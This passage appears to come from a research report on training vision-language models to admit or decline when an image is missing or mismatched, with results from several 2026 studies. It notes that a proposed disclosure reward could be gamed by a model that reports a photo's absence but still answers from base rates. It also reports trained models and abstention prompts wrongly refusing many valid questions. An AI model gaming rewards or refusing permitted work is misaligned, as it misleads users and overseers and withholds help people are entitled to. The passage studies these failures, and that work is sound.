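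As it stands, the proposal has a major flaw. A model could earn the maximum reward for disclosure by correctly reporting whether a photo had arrived, even if it still answered every question from the base rate.

The remedy is to add the test set's third version, with evidence for a different answer, and to reward the model for changing its answer to match. *CARGO-VL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with questions that come with an image and a text. Each question has four versions, in which both sources are right, only the image is, only the text is, or neither is. The model earns rewards for each version and for responding correctly across all four, which includes relying on the right source and abstaining when neither supports an answer. Penalties discourage unsafe answers and needless abstention.

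The improvement was modest. When only the image was right, the trained model followed it 48% of the time, compared with 44% after finetuning on examples alone.

*Evidence-RL* (2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on the object that should support it within a single image. The method blanks out that object and checks whether this weakens the model's support for the answer more than blanking out other regions does. Correct answers that depend on the right object receive more reward.

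The simple reward would also penalize a model that has a photo but truthfully says it relied on the base rate. Swapping the photo would show whether the disclosure was accurate, as it does in testing, but this requires more runs per question, so a trainer might do it for only a sample of questions.

### Whether the training carries over to new gaps

The best evidence on this comes from Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), who trained models to decline when an image does not support the question, in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They argue that ordinary training does little to prevent mirages because it barely penalizes a model for ignoring the image when the wording of the question already suggests the answer. They add that the training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to them.

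The training method TIDE first teaches a model to match questions with the right images. It then shows each question with four images: the correct one, a blank, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The model must answer when shown the correct image and decline when shown the other three. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of unsupported answers to blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Human checks suggested that the judge scoring the answers counted too many as unsupported, so the true rates are probably lower.

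The trained models also declined questions they could have answered, at rates that varied widely between runs of the same recipe. Four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions with valid images. One run of InternVL3-8B wrongly declined 44%, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 53% to 36%. After training, developers can still reduce wrongful refusals by accepting more unsupported answers. Ahmed and colleagues made the words that begin a refusal less likely, which cut one model's wrongful refusals from 29% to 10% but raised its unsupported answers from 6% to 10%. The paired-prompt method might need the same adjustment, because evidence is missing far more often in its training data than in actual use.

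The training carried over well to new subjects. When the researchers left out one of ten subjects, such as chest X-rays, during training and then tested the model on it, the model gave unsupported answers 9.0% of the time on average, compared with 8.5% when training covered all ten.

It carried over poorly to new kinds of gap:

| Images in the finetuning data | Unsupported answers, blank image | Unsupported answers, wrong image of the same kind |
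|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 72% | 37% |
| Correct only | 100% | 94% |
| Correct and blank | 0% | 92% |
| Correct and wrong image of the same kind | 62% | 25% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17% |

Finetuning on correct images alone made mirages more common, and adding blank images to the training data fixed the problem only for blank images. Training the model to decline unanswerable text questions about valid images did not help much either, and the overall rate of unsupported answers was still 77%. A developer who trained only on failed uploads could therefore end up with a model that reports every missing photo but still confidently interprets a photo of the wrong patient.

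Whether a model detects a given kind of gap can also depend on the question. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Gemma-4-31B refused to answer 293 of 300 questions about spatial layout when it had no image, but only 21 of 700 questions about counting objects. Training pairs should therefore cover many kinds of question as well as many kinds of gap, including failed uploads, wrong files, cut-off documents and searches that use the wrong term. The developer should leave at least one kind of gap out of training and test the model on it before release.

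### When a prompt or a software flag is enough

Training is the most expensive of the available methods, and an instruction can sometimes do the job. One sentence stopped nearly all the gap-filling in Mohammadi's pilot. With images, instructions had a higher cost. Ahmed and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Method | Unsupported answers to blank or wrong images | Valid questions wrongly declined |
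|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 2% |
| Instruction to abstain when necessary | 7% | 38% |
| Instruction to judge first whether the image fits | 1% | 71% |
| Separate detector that compares image and question | 6% | 26% |
| Training | 6% | 29% |

The detector looks as good as training here, but it can only block answers, whereas training can also improve them. With valid images, the trained model answered 45% of questions correctly, compared with 38% for the model with the detector. Training also did better than the detector on most of the other models.

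A trained model was also less affected by an instruction to answer directly. The instruction raised the untrained model's rate of unsupported answers from 45% to 90%, but raised the trained model's rate only from 14% to 16%. This matters because people often ask for short answers.

For a failed upload, a software flag is still better than any of these methods, because it doesn't depend on the model's reply. Training is more useful for gaps that ordinary software cannot detect, such as a photo of the wrong mole. Some of the training pairs should include the software's flag, so the model learns to say which parts of its answer the missing file affects.
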